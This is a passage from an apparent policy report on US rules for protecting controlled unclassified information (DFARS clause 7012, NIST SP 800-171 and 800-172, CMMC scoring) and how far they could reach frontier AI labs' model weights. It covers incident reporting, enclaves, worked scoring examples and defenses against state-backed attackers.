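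Another advantage is that the CUI categories are public and holders can challenge a designation. Federal oversight of frontier models in 2026 had neither feature. The June letter went to one company, and the administration's framework for reviewing new models was still unpublished in October. That month, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that US companies' open-weight models were exempt, though the exemption was not in any public text. A published category would at least let companies know whether they were in it.

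On the other hand, a category for weights might expand to cover related material. A lab saves many versions of a model during training, makes smaller models from the large one, and writes papers about how it trained them. Officials who feared blame for a leak would have a reason to treat much of this as protected. Rules against over-marking already exist, but the Pentagon has had trouble marking paper documents, which gives little reason to expect that officials would make finer distinctions for AI.

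Researchers have worried about the CUI rules from the start. The Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) reports that the Archives, while drafting the regulation, received a few comments about applying the security requirements outside the government, mostly from academic and research bodies. A university group that studies the inner workings of a model needs access to its weights. If each such group had to meet 110 security requirements first, many would work only on open models, and fewer outsiders would examine the most important systems. The CUI rules conflict more directly with open release, since a developer can't both guard weights under them and post the weights online. A law could exempt developers who publish, as the 2025 export control did, but then a lab could escape the security rules by publishing its weights.

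The last objection is that the borrowed standard would be too weak against the attackers that matter and slow to improve. In June 2026 the National Archives regulation still incorporated the June 2015 edition of SP 800-171, with updates to January 2016, and the Archives would have to publish a notice of change before enforcing any other edition. A lab that pointed to its compliance with a fixed list of requirements might also find it harder to justify spending more on security. Congress could reduce the problem by treating the requirements as a minimum and directing an agency to update them on a schedule, but the agency would then need staff who understood how frontier labs store and use their weights.

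## How do defense contracts bind a private company to protect data?

The National Archives regulation binds private firms only through agreements, so the Pentagon puts the duty to protect CUI into its contracts as standard clauses. A contracting officer, who signs for the government, selects the clauses by following the FAR and DFARS, and a bidder normally can't remove them. Because the duty comes from the contract, two companies can hold copies of the same drawing when only one of them has to protect it.

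### The basic clause

The FAR's basic safeguarding clause requires 15 controls and goes into contracts under which a company's computers may hold federal contract information. It covers purchases of commercial products and services but not commercial off-the-shelf items, which the government buys in the same form as other customers. None of the controls requires the company to tell the government about a break-in.

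### The main defense clause

The Pentagon's main clause for protecting data is DFARS 252.204-7012, which contractors call "7012". It protects covered defense information, which includes controlled technical information and the categories in the CUI Registry. The clause covers this information only if the Pentagon identifies it and supplies it for the contract work, or if the contractor collects, develops, uses or stores it in support of that work. The Pentagon includes the clause even when it buys commercial products and services, unless it is buying only off-the-shelf items.

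A contractor must provide "adequate security" on every system that handles this information. The official text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), defines this as protection in proportion to the probability and consequences of loss or misuse. The contractor must at least meet the requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and must add other measures when it "reasonably determines" that they may be necessary. A company holding information that a foreign intelligence service badly wants may therefore have to do more than the standard requires. But the contractor makes that judgment itself, so the Pentagon would have difficulty enforcing this requirement.

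The clause also lets a contractor ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to rule that a requirement doesn't apply or that another measure works equally well. A lab might need such a ruling if a standard control didn't suit a cluster of thousands of AI chips.

A contractor that stores covered defense information with an outside cloud company must ensure that the service meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. FedRAMP is the government's program for approving cloud services, and Moderate is the middle of its three main levels. The cloud company must also comply with the clause's rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. A separate clause covers cloud services that a contractor runs on the Pentagon's behalf, and the Department of Defense's guidance to contractors (2020) also treats the two situations separately.

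### Scores, CMMC status and the 2026 rewrite

Four other DFARS provisions deal with proof of compliance. Before 2026, 252.204-7019 required bidders to have a recent SP 800-171 score on file, and 252.204-7020 covered how contractors and government assessors produced those scores. CMMC then added 252.204-7025, which specifies the CMMC status bidders need, and 252.204-7021, which requires the winner to keep that status for the life of the contract.

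The Pentagon rewrote this part of the DFARS through a class deviation, which instructs contracting officers to use text that differs from the published regulation. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), the new text took effect on 1 February 2026, and formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow. *The FAR Is Being Rewritten* (2026), a guide by the consultancy USFCR, notes that contracts from before that date still use the old clause numbers.

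| Old number | Subject | After the rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAR 52.204-21 | Basic safeguarding | Now 52.240-93, with the same 15 controls |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Protecting data and reporting incidents | Same number |
| DFARS 252.204-7019 | Bidders' posted scores | Dropped |
| DFARS 252.204-7020 | Assessments against SP 800-171 | Now 252.240-7997, without the basic self-assessment |
| DFARS 252.204-7021 | CMMC status during the contract | Same number |
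| DFARS 252.204-7025 | CMMC notice to bidders | Same number |

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (July 2026) ties clause 7012 to Revision 2 of SP 800-171, whereas the clause's older text refers to whichever revision is in effect when the Pentagon invites bids.

The renumbered assessment clause now covers only assessments by government staff. A contractor must give them access to its facilities, systems and personnel. In a "medium" assessment, the assessors review documents and question the contractor. In a "high" assessment, they also check that the security plan matches what the company has done. The contractor has 14 business days to dispute the findings, and the government's result overrides any other assessment.

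It is less clear who still has to post a self-assessed score. MSLaw reads the rewrite as leaving that subject entirely to CMMC, while Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) says contractors must keep posting scores. Both can be right, because older contracts still contain the old clause and 7021 requires a contractor to enter its self-assessment results in the Pentagon's database. Until 9 November 2028, however, the July text lets program offices decide case by case whether to include 7021. A company with a new contract that includes 7012 but not 7021 appears to have no contractual duty to post a score.

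Where 7021 applies, the company must have the required status for each system that handles federal contract information or CUI for the contract. Before it hires a subcontractor for work involving such information, the company must check that the subcontractor also has the right status. A revision of 3 September added the suspension of third-party certification to the DFARS text (Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* (2026)).

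### A break-in at a subcontractor

Suppose an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract hires a machine shop to make brackets, and the shop sends the brackets and their drawing to a small firm for heat treatment. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia precision manufacturer, told the House subcommittee in November that her company can't simply remove the sensitive parts of such drawings, because suppliers would lose critical manufacturing details (MeriTalk).

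Because the heat-treatment firm will handle covered defense information, the machine shop must include 7012 in the subcontract and may change only the names of the parties. The machine shop must also determine whether the information it passes on still qualifies for protection, consulting the contracting officer if necessary. If the machine shop leaves the clause out, it breaches its own contract, but the heat-treatment firm has no duty to the Pentagon under 7012.

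At nine on a Monday morning, a technician at the heat-treatment firm finds a remote-control program on the computer that holds the drawing. The clause counts a "potentially adverse effect" on a system as an incident, so the firm must report it even without proof that anyone took the drawing. It has 72 hours from discovery, until nine on Thursday, to report to the Pentagon through an online portal. Filing requires a digital certificate that the Pentagon accepts, and a small firm without one may lose part of the three days getting it.

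The firm must also find out which computers, accounts and data the intruder compromised, and check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached. It must send the malicious program to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, and the clause forbids sending it to the contracting officer.

The heat-treatment firm reports directly to the Pentagon, not through its customers. The portal assigns the report a number, which the firm gives to the machine shop "as soon as practicable", and the machine shop passes it to the aircraft maker. The clause doesn't require the firm to share the report with either of them. Unless its subcontracts require more, the aircraft maker may therefore learn of an incident two tiers down without learning whether the intruder copied its bracket.

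For at least 90 days after reporting, the heat-treatment firm must keep images of the affected systems and its records of network traffic. During that time, the Pentagon can ask for the evidence or decline it. If it asks, it can also demand access to equipment for a forensic investigation. The Pentagon must guard against unauthorized release of the firm's trade secrets, but it may share what it learns with law enforcement and organizations the incident might affect, or for national security purposes.

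Contracting officers may not treat a report by itself as evidence that the firm's security was inadequate. They must first consult the cybersecurity staff of their part of the Pentagon. This removes one reason to hide a break-in, although the machine shop remains free to take its business elsewhere. A bigger weakness is that the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the firm discovers the incident. If an intruder copies the drawing unnoticed, nobody has to report anything. The same would be true if the intruder copied a file of model weights.

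### What the labs signed

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to four frontier labs in 2025, first to OpenAI in June and then to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July (Breaking Defense, 2025). Each award was worth up to $200 million (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*), but the Pentagon did not promise to spend that much.

Anthropic described its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement". Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research and prototypes. They aren't procurement contracts, so the FAR and DFARS generally don't govern them, and the two sides negotiate the terms. They exist largely to attract companies that would avoid an ordinary defense contract.

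The other three awards probably have the same form, since some press coverage placed all four under the same authority. But the companies and reporters often just wrote "contract", as a Google executive did in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) and a Fortune reporter did in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). The 2025 announcements don't show who holds an agreement in late 2026. Anthropic's agreement would run until mid-2027 unless either side ended it early.

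### Whether the clauses apply

The clauses don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements, which are not among the types of award covered by the rules. The July class deviation covers "contracts and subcontracts", and clause 7021 goes into contracts, task orders and delivery orders.

The parties can still write the same terms into an other transaction agreement. In July 2026 a Department of Defense memo ordered contracting officers and "agreements officers", who sign other transaction agreements, to remove third-party CMMC requirements from existing "contracts or agreements". The order suggests that some of these agreements contained CMMC terms, but it doesn't show that any of the labs' agreements did. Neither the labs nor the Pentagon appears to have published the full terms of the labs' agreements.

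The National Archives regulation narrows the gap for the government's own information. It covers all kinds of agreements, so if the Pentagon gives a lab CUI under an other transaction agreement, the Pentagon should require the lab to protect that information.

xAI also announced that it had joined the General Services Administration schedule, a list of commercial offers from which agencies can order. A Pentagon order placed that way is a contract, and 7012 exempts companies selling only off-the-shelf items, not everyone selling a commercial product. A standard chatbot that the Pentagon buys unchanged may qualify for that exemption, though it is debatable whether access to an online service counts as an "item". The case for exemption would be much weaker for a model that a lab adapts for government users.

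The clause can also affect a lab that has no agreement with the Pentagon. If an engineer at a defense contractor pastes a controlled drawing into a commercial chatbot, the contractor is using an outside cloud service to process covered defense information. Before doing that, the contractor must ensure that the lab's service meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate and follows the clause's reporting rules. As customers, large defense contractors could therefore impose some security terms on labs, and a lab that refused would lose their business.

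### Which of a lab's systems a clause would reach

The 7012 clause requires a contractor to protect its "covered contractor information systems". These are unclassified systems that it owns or operates, or that others operate for it, and that process, store or transmit covered defense information. Signing the contract doesn't bring the whole company under the clause, because the clause covers only systems that handle this information.

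If a lab accepts 7012 and fine-tunes a model on restricted Air Force maintenance manuals, the clause would cover the storage holding the manuals, the chips that process them during training, and the computers engineers use to open them. If the fine-tuned weights count as CUI, it would also cover the servers that run the model and any backups. It wouldn't cover the cluster where the lab is training its next commercial model, provided no controlled data goes there.

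Most companies would respond by building an enclave, a separate group of systems reserved for the government work. This is legitimate and saves money. To fine-tune its original model there, the lab would have to place a copy inside the enclave. The security controls would protect that copy but not the lab's other copies, and a thief could get the model by stealing any one of those.

The basic clause might reach further. Questions that Pentagon staff type into a chatbot can be federal contract information, since the government supplies them under a contract and doesn't intend to publish them. If the clause applied, its controls would cover the servers that answer those questions, which also hold the model's weights in memory.

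A lab's commercial weights probably aren't covered defense information under 7012, even if the lab used them to do the contract work. The definition could be read to cover them, because it includes information that a contractor "used" in support of the contract and doesn't repeat the CUI rule's condition that the information belong to or be made for the government. But the definition also depends on the CUI Registry, so the weights would probably fall outside it for the same reasons that they aren't CUI.

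On the ordinary reading of 7012, a lab that had signed the clause would not have to tell the Pentagon if someone stole its most valuable weights from its research cluster, because the cluster would hold no covered defense information. The only exception would be an incident that hampered work the contract designates as operationally critical, such as support for military transport. To learn of such a theft, the Pentagon would need to negotiate a special term covering the weights wherever the lab keeps them. An other transaction agreement could include one, but the lab would have to agree to protect its main commercial asset on the government's terms for an award worth at most $200 million.

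## What does NIST SP 800-171 require, and how is compliance scored?

A defense contractor that accepts clause 7012 must meet Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 security requirements in 14 families. The families range from personnel security, with two requirements, to access control, with 22. Most requirements are a single sentence, such as "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts." Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020), was last updated in January 2021.

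NIST took the "basic" requirements for contractors from a federal standard on minimum security and the "derived" ones from SP 800-53, its catalog of controls for the government's own computers. It used the catalog's moderate baseline, the set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

NIST SP 800-171 is designed to protect confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who shouldn't see it. It covers the accuracy and availability of data less thoroughly. For example, it has no family of requirements on contingency planning, and its requirement on backups covers keeping the copies secret but not making them.

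### Five requirements in plain terms

Multi-factor authentication means proving one's identity with at least two different kinds of evidence, such as something the user knows (a password), has (a hardware token) or is (a fingerprint). According to CSF Tools' reference page *3.5.3*, companies need it for every privileged (administrator) account and for ordinary accounts that log in over a network. An ordinary employee who logs in directly to one machine needs only a password.

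Encryption used to protect CUI must be "FIPS-validated", meaning that a laboratory has tested that particular software or hardware against a federal standard and the government has certified the result. A strong algorithm in an untested program does not qualify. The rule can conflict with good security practice, because a patched version of the software may no longer be the validated one.

An audit log records who did what on a system, and when. The company must keep logs and be able to trace each action to one person, so a shared "admin" account is a problem. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) gives the example of a company that accidentally grants an ordinary user administrator rights. Its monitoring software detects that user doing something only administrators should do, and the company corrects the error. The guide also advises that the staff who control access should not manage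 the logs, since an insider with both jobs could hide his own misconduct.

Least privilege means that each account can do only what its owner's job requires. In the guide's example, everyone starts with a basic account that can't change system settings, and the company gives administrator rights to a few people who need them. Under a related requirement, administrators must use an ordinary account for ordinary tasks. Then, if an administrator picks up malicious software while searching the web for repair instructions, the attacker gets an account with few powers.

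Boundary protection covers traffic at the edge of a company's network and at important points inside it. Companies typically put a firewall between their network and the internet, and often use more firewalls to separate sensitive data from the rest of the network. They may also use a proxy, a device that intercepts traffic in both directions and blocks any that breaks the rules.

None of these requirements mandates a particular product, and many leave the details to the company. For example, the company decides how many failed logins lock an account, and it can choose any interval up to a year for tasks it must do "periodically". Two companies can therefore meet the same requirement with quite different levels of strictness.

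### How an assessor decides whether a company meets a requirement

A companion document, SP 800-171A, breaks the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives, according to Agile IT's *Prepare for CMMC Level 2 Assessment*, a vendor's guide. The least privilege requirement has four objectives. The company must have identified its privileged accounts, limited access to them, identified its security functions (such as creating accounts and choosing what to log), and limited access to those. Failing one objective means failing the whole requirement, so a company that restricts its administrator accounts carefully but has never listed its security functions gets no credit for least privilege.

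Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test whether a safeguard works. An interview shows what staff believe, a policy shows what the company intended, and a test shows what happens. In its assessment guide, DoD expects most objectives to need a test, although assessors choose their methods and needn't use all three. They cannot accept drafts as evidence. A company that assesses itself should apply the same criteria.

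A requirement can count as met even though the company hasn't fully implemented it. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the section of the CMMC regulation on scoring, allows this in several cases:

- The requirement doesn't apply to the company's systems.
- The Pentagon's chief information officer has ruled that another measure works equally well.
- Full compliance isn't feasible for a particular system, such as a piece of test equipment, and the company has documented this "enduring exception".
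- A fault has appeared in a safeguard that the company had already put in place, and it is working on a known fix.

The last case covers a patch that breaks an encryption program's validation. Allowing this makes sense, because otherwise every company would fail whenever something needed repair. But the regulation sets no standard limit on how long such a deficiency may last, so a company can have a perfect score despite known weaknesses.

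### The system security plan

A company needs a system security plan before it can be assessed. The plan describes the system's boundary, its operating environment, its connections to other systems, and how the company meets each requirement. NIST prescribes no format or level of detail, so a plan can be short.

Without an up-to-date plan, the assessment can't be completed and the company gets no score, because the assessor needs to know which computers hold CUI and which safeguard is supposed to meet each requirement. The plan may describe safeguards that the company only intends to install, but the requirements those safeguards are meant to meet still count as unmet.

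### Scoping and enclaves

Revision 2 itself allows a company to keep CUI in an enclave and apply the 110 requirements only there. The regulation sorts equipment into five categories, which DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) explains. For the machine shop with the bracket drawing, they might look like this:

| Category | Example at the machine shop | What the assessor checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
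| CUI assets | The file server and engineers' laptops that hold the drawing | All 110 requirements |
| Security protection assets | The firewall and the log-monitoring service | The requirements relevant to the protection they provide |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Office computers that could hold the drawing, but which company policy forbids staff to use for it | The security plan, and a limited check if something raises questions |
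| Specialized assets | A computer-controlled milling machine | The security plan only |
| Out-of-scope assets | A payroll computer on a separate network | Nothing |

To put a computer out of scope, the shop must separate it from the CUI. Physical separation means no connection at all, so staff can move data only by hand, for instance on a USB drive. Logical separation means the machines are connected, but software or network equipment, such as a firewall, stops data from passing between them. The shop can also keep the drawing on a central server and let engineers view it remotely. A laptop that only displays the server's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements is out of scope.

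The savings can be large, since a company with 200 employees may need only ten of them to handle CUI. An enclave also improves security by keeping the data in fewer places. NIST accepts that the rest of the company may be less secure, because it holds that a company shouldn't have to protect its other operations beyond its own needs.

The assessment doesn't cover anything else the company values, including its own product designs, customer lists and most of its email, so the score doesn't measure how well the company protects them.

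The company also decides for itself which systems are in scope, and it can easily make mistakes. If an engineer once emailed the drawing to a colleague through the ordinary office system, that system holds CUI and should have been in scope, so the score would cover the wrong set of computers. The milling machine is another weak point. It may store the bracket's dimensions, but at this level the assessor only reads the company's description of how it manages the machine. The limited checks on office computers are not allowed to materially increase the length or cost of the assessment.

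A company needs a new assessment if it changes the boundary significantly, for example through a merger. Its annual statement of compliance is enough for smaller changes inside the boundary, such as adding a few laptops under the existing plan.

### The score

Every company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet: five if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. The scale is older than CMMC. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, it follows the method the Pentagon introduced in 2020. Contractors post the result in the Supplier Performance Risk System, so people often call it the SPRS score.

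Two requirements allow partial credit. A company loses three points if it uses multi-factor authentication only for administrators and remote users, and five if it doesn't use it at all. It loses three points for using unvalidated encryption and five for using none. A company gets no credit for partly meeting any other requirement.

The regulation assigns five points to 42 requirements, three points to 14 and one point to 51. Multi-factor authentication and encryption can cost up to five each, and the system security plan has no point value because there is no score without it. A company with a plan and nothing else would lose 210 + 42 + 51 + 10 = 313 points, which gives the lowest possible score, -203. Adding up the points by family shows where the weight lies:

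| Family | Requirements | Most points a company can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | 22 | 54 |
| Awareness and training | 3 | 11 |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | 19 |
| Configuration management | 9 | 33 |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | 27 |
| Incident response | 3 | 11 |
| Maintenance | 6 | 18 |
| Media protection | 9 | 23 |
| Personnel security | 2 | 8 |
| Physical protection | 6 | 14 |
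| Risk assessment | 3 | 9 |
| Security assessment | 4 | 13 |
| System and communications protection | 16 | 42 |
| System and information integrity | 7 | 31 |

The nine requirements on configuration management, which cover how a company sets up its computers and controls changes to them, carry disproportionate weight in the score. Some of the point values are debatable. A company loses five points for failing to scan for vulnerabilities but only one for failing to fix what the scans find, although a separate five-point requirement covers correcting flaws in general. The requirements to control where CUI flows, protect it in storage and divide sensitive duties between people are also worth only one point each, though all three bear directly on theft.

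### A worked example

Suppose the machine shop assesses itself and finds ten unmet requirements:

- Four cost five points each. The shop has no multi-factor authentication, no vulnerability scans, no procedure for handling incidents and no control over which programs its computers may run.
- Three cost three points each. It hasn't applied least privilege, doesn't screen staff before giving them access to CUI, and uses encryption that lacks validation.
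- Three cost one point each. It lets staff reuse old passwords, hasn't divided sensitive duties and has never tested its incident response.

The shop loses 20 + 9 + 3 = 32 points and scores 78. It could still have bid under the Pentagon's older clause on scores, but it is ten points short of the minimum for conditional status under CMMC. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the full regulation, sets that minimum at 80 percent of the maximum, or 88 points. Conditional status lets a company win contracts while it closes its remaining gaps, which it must do within 180 days.

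If the shop started vulnerability scans and wrote an incident procedure, it would gain ten points and reach 88, but it would still fail. A company may not defer any requirement worth more than one point, except encryption that works but lacks validation. The shop would have to fix all four five-point gaps, apply least privilege and start screening staff. It would then score 104 and could put the other four items in a plan of action. A company that has met 109 requirements but has no incident procedure scores 105 and still can't get conditional status.

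The regulation also bars six requirements from the plan of action, whatever their point value: the system security plan, controls on connections to outside systems, controls on what the company posts publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and control of keys and other means of entry. All but the security plan are worth one point each and also appear in the basic safeguards for federal contract information. The other basic safeguards are worth three or five points each. Together, the two rules mean that a company must meet everything in the tier below before it can get even conditional status for CUI.

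A company can put off at most 22 one-point requirements, because each one lowers its score by a point and it needs at least 88 out of 110. These could include protecting stored CUI and controlling where it flows, so for up to six months a company with conditional status might lack some of the safeguards most relevant to theft. To get full status, the company must meet every requirement that applies to it.

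### Revision 3

In May 2024, NIST replaced Revision 2 with a third revision, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), which keeps the same aim of confidentiality and applies to the same kinds of systems. Revision 3 cuts the number of requirements from 110 to 97 but doesn't reduce the work. ComplianceForge, a vendor of compliance documents, counts 297 separate duties within the 97 requirements. By its count, assessment objectives rose from 320 to 510 because NIST combined some requirements and spelled out others in more detail. The vendor has some interest in making the change look large, but the rise in objectives alone suggests that assessments would take longer.

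Revision 3 requires multi-factor authentication for "privileged and non-privileged accounts", according to CSF Tools' *03.05.03*, and drops the distinction between network and local logins. An employee who could log in locally with only a password now needs a second factor. Revision 3 also leaves blanks in some requirements that an agency can fill in for its contractors, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. Doing so would remove some of the discretion that lets companies meet Revision 2 with very different degrees of strictness.

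The Pentagon still holds contractors to Revision 2. Under the older text of clause 7012, Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts as soon as NIST published it, but the Pentagon prevented this with a class deviation in 2024 and kept Revision 2 when it rewrote the clause in 2026. The CMMC regulation specifies the 2020 edition of Revision 2, with its 2021 updates, and the 2018 edition of the assessment objectives. The point values and the 88-point minimum depend on Revision 2's list of 110 requirements. To adopt Revision 3, the Pentagon would have to amend the regulation, write a new scoring table and retrain assessors.

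This gives contractors a stable target, which matters to small companies that may need years to meet the current one. It also means the Pentagon assesses them against requirements that NIST has withdrawn, and those requirements will become more outdated if NIST revises the standard again. If the proposed rule for civilian agencies is finalized with Revision 3, a company that sells to both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may have to satisfy two revisions, possibly on the same computers.

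## What does NIST SP 800-172 add against state-backed attackers?

NIST SP 800-172 adds security requirements for contractors whose CUI a foreign government is likely to pursue. It is based on the assumption that such an attacker will sometimes get in, so many of the requirements are for detecting intruders or limiting what they can do. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) lists 35 requirements, and the Pentagon chose 24 of them for Level 3, the highest level of CMMC. NIST replaced that edition in May 2026, but CMMC still uses the 2021 version.

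### Why NIST wrote a second standard

The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 "are not designed to address the APT," Ross and colleagues write. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is an attacker with the skill and money to combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception, who keeps trying over a long period and adapts when defenders respond. The term usually refers to a government's hacking teams. The law firm Wiley gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026).

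An intelligence service that wants one particular drawing may have nowhere else to get it, so it can't always move on to an easier victim when it runs into good security, as a criminal gang can. Instead, it can wait for an employee to make a mistake, or it can tamper with software that the company buys from a supplier. NIST SP 800-172 therefore tells companies to assume that some attacks will succeed over time. It covers the accuracy and availability of data as well as its confidentiality, since this kind of attacker may want to sabotage a program or keep a hidden foothold for later.

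This extra protection applies only when an agency decides that the information is connected to a critical program or a "high value asset" and writes the requirements into a contract or other agreement. No category of CUI requires it automatically. The Pentagon counts a program as critical if it significantly increases military capabilities or extends the life of an essential system. The 2021 edition doesn't tell agencies which programs qualify.

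Agencies also choose which requirements to use. About two-thirds of the 35 have blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how often a company must test its defenses. As with SP 800-171, a company can keep the sensitive data in an enclave and apply the requirements only there. It can also hire outside firms to do some of the work.

### The three strategies

Ross and colleagues assign each requirement to one or two of three strategies. Counting the labels shows how many requirements support each strategy, and how many of those the Pentagon kept for Level 3:

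| Strategy | Example | 2021 edition | CMMC Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration-resistant architecture | Dual authorization | 19 | 14 |
| Damage-limiting operations | Threat hunting | 13 | 11 |
| Designing for cyber resiliency and survivability | Deception | 7 | 2 |

The columns add up to more than 35 and 24 because a few requirements support two strategies.

Penetration-resistant architecture means building systems so that an attacker has trouble getting in and moving from one computer to another. Suppose the machine shop's bracket is for a new bomber that the Pentagon treats as a critical program. Under dual authorization, two authorized people must approve a critical or sensitive operation. If the shop applied this rule to copying the whole drawing archive, neither a dishonest administrator nor an attacker with one administrator's stolen password could copy it alone. Two employees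 could still collude, so companies should consider rotating the approvers. The requirement doesn't list the critical operations, so the protection depends on the company choosing them sensibly.

Another requirement under this strategy is to rebuild selected computers regularly from a known, trusted copy. Rebuilding can remove malicious software that a skilled attacker has kept hidden. It won't help if the attacker has tampered with the trusted copy or can log back in with a stolen password.

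Damage-limiting operations are meant to find intruders quickly and limit the harm they do. One requirement is a security operations center, a team that monitors the company's systems and responds to incidents. The agency sets the center's hours. Staffing a single desk around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, so a small machine shop would almost certainly hire an outside firm. The 2021 edition allows this, but the enhanced requirements then also apply to the firm's service.

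Threat hunting means searching a company's systems for intruders who have already got past its defenses. Hunters look for traces such as unusual network traffic, unexpected changes to files and malicious code. If they learned that a group disguises stolen data as routine software updates, for example, they could search the company's records for updates at odd hours. Hunting also makes the Pentagon's 72-hour reporting rule more useful, because a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't discovered.

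Designing for cyber resiliency and survivability means building systems that keep working through an attack and are harder for an attacker to understand. One requirement is to use deception. The shop could put a decoy server on its network, or plant a file that reveals when someone has taken it. It could also mix false drawings with real ones, so that a thief couldn't trust what he had stolen. But a machinist might then make a part from a false drawing, so the shop must coordinate any disinformation with the agency and should plan how to keep false data away from its own staff.

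A related requirement is to move data or functions around, or to split information across several systems so that breaking into one doesn't expose all of it. This might also work for a large file of model weights.

### What CMMC Level 3 includes

A company at Level 3 must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 and 24 that the Pentagon selected from SP 800-172. It needs a Level 2 certification before DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own team, can assess it for Level 3. Because Level 3 is for the most sensitive CUI, most defense contractors would never need it.

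*NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3*, a guide by the compliance vendor FutureFeed, lists the 24 requirements by number. (It gives 39 as the total in the 2021 edition, perhaps because it counts requirements with two strategies twice.) The 24 include threat hunting, the security operations center, an incident response team, penetration testing and isolation of sensitive systems. They also include all seven risk assessment requirements, two of which cover suppliers.

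The Pentagon left out 11 requirements:

- dual authorization
- automated management of passwords on systems that can't use multi-factor authentication
- enhanced screening of staff
- diversity among system components
- unpredictable changes to systems
- deception
- moving or splitting up data and functions
- ongoing monitoring for suspicious behavior
- regular rebuilding from a trusted copy
- removal of CUI that the company no longer needs
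- verification that critical software and hardware work correctly

Some of these omissions matter less than they seem, because SP 800-171 already requires companies to monitor their systems, screen staff and divide sensitive duties between people. Others are understandable. Ross and colleagues accept that diversity may be impractical for smaller companies, and an assessor would struggle to judge whether a deception was good enough.

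Ross and colleagues recommend balancing requirements across the three strategies, but Level 3 includes only two of the seven that support resiliency. Level 3 is also fairly weak against insiders. If companies receive adverse information about someone with access to CUI, they must protect their systems, for instance by limiting that person's access. But they don't have to screen staff more thoroughly beforehand or require a second person to approve sensitive operations. An intelligence service that recruits an employee with no bad record would get past the personnel requirements.

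### Revision 3

NIST published the final version of Revision 3 on 13 May 2026, together with new assessment procedures. It skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match the current revision of SP 800-171, though some guides, including Wiley's, call the 2021 edition Revision 2.

The new edition adds 80 requirements, more than twice as many as the whole 2021 edition had, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. NIST also withdrew 12 requirements and significantly changed another 12. Much of the new material covers how companies buy technology and manage their suppliers. Other additions cover access control, dividing networks into separate parts, tracking equipment and detecting threats. The draft, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), added families of requirements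 on planning, acquisition and supply chain risk, and rewrote existing requirements to make them less ambiguous.

The requirements in the final version of Revision 3 still apply only when an agency selects them, and Pillitteri and Ross (2026) don't expect agencies to select them all. An agency could put some of them into a contract now.

CMMC still uses the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172 because its regulation specifies that edition. Level 3 contractors would therefore have to meet requirements from an edition that NIST has withdrawn, as they already do with SP 800-171. According to Wiley, the Pentagon has said it intends to update the requirements through further rulemaking. It would probably have to adopt the new editions of both standards together, since NIST organized the new SP 800-172 to fit Revision 3 of SP 800-171.

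### Do the enhanced requirements stop these attackers?

The 2021 edition includes no measurements of how well its requirements work. For each one, Ross and colleagues list "potential effects" on the attacker, which they group as redirecting, precluding, impeding, limiting or exposing the attack. Threat hunting, for example, might remove an intruder, shorten the attack and reveal the intruder's methods. These are reasonable engineering judgments, but they don't show how often hunters find a skilled intruder or how quickly.

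The 2021 edition lists no direct effect on the attacker for two requirements, both part of Level 3. One is to give analysts advanced automation, and the other is to record in the system security plan why the company chose a particular solution. They may still help indirectly. Automation, for example, could help a team that would otherwise miss important alerts because it receives too many to read.

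Revision 3 has a somewhat better empirical basis. Ross and Pillitteri based some of the additions in the draft on threat intelligence and data from cyberattacks. Such data can show which techniques attackers use, and therefore which defenses are worth requiring, but not whether companies that meet the requirements lose less information.

Measuring how well the SP 800-172 requirements work would be difficult. A company with a good security operations center may report more intrusions than its competitors because it notices more of them. Companies at CMMC Level 3 also hold the information that foreign governments want most, so they might suffer more thefts than other contractors even if the requirements worked well.

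A fairer test would have the same red team (hackers hired to test defenses) attack companies with and without the enhanced requirements, then record how far it got and how long each company took to notice. Level 3 already requires penetration testing and regular reviews of whether a company's defenses work, so companies would produce some evidence of this kind. But neither requirement makes them publish the results, and they have good reasons not to. Red teams also work with limited time and money and under agreed rules, so even a good result wouldn't show that a company could keep out an intelligence service.

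Ross and colleagues acknowledge that some of the defenses also create new risks. A password manager gives attackers a single place to look for every password. Using different products makes it harder for one piece of malicious code to spread, but each product may have its own flaws. Repeatedly moving data gives a company's own security staff more to track, and rebuilding computers too often can make the system unstable.

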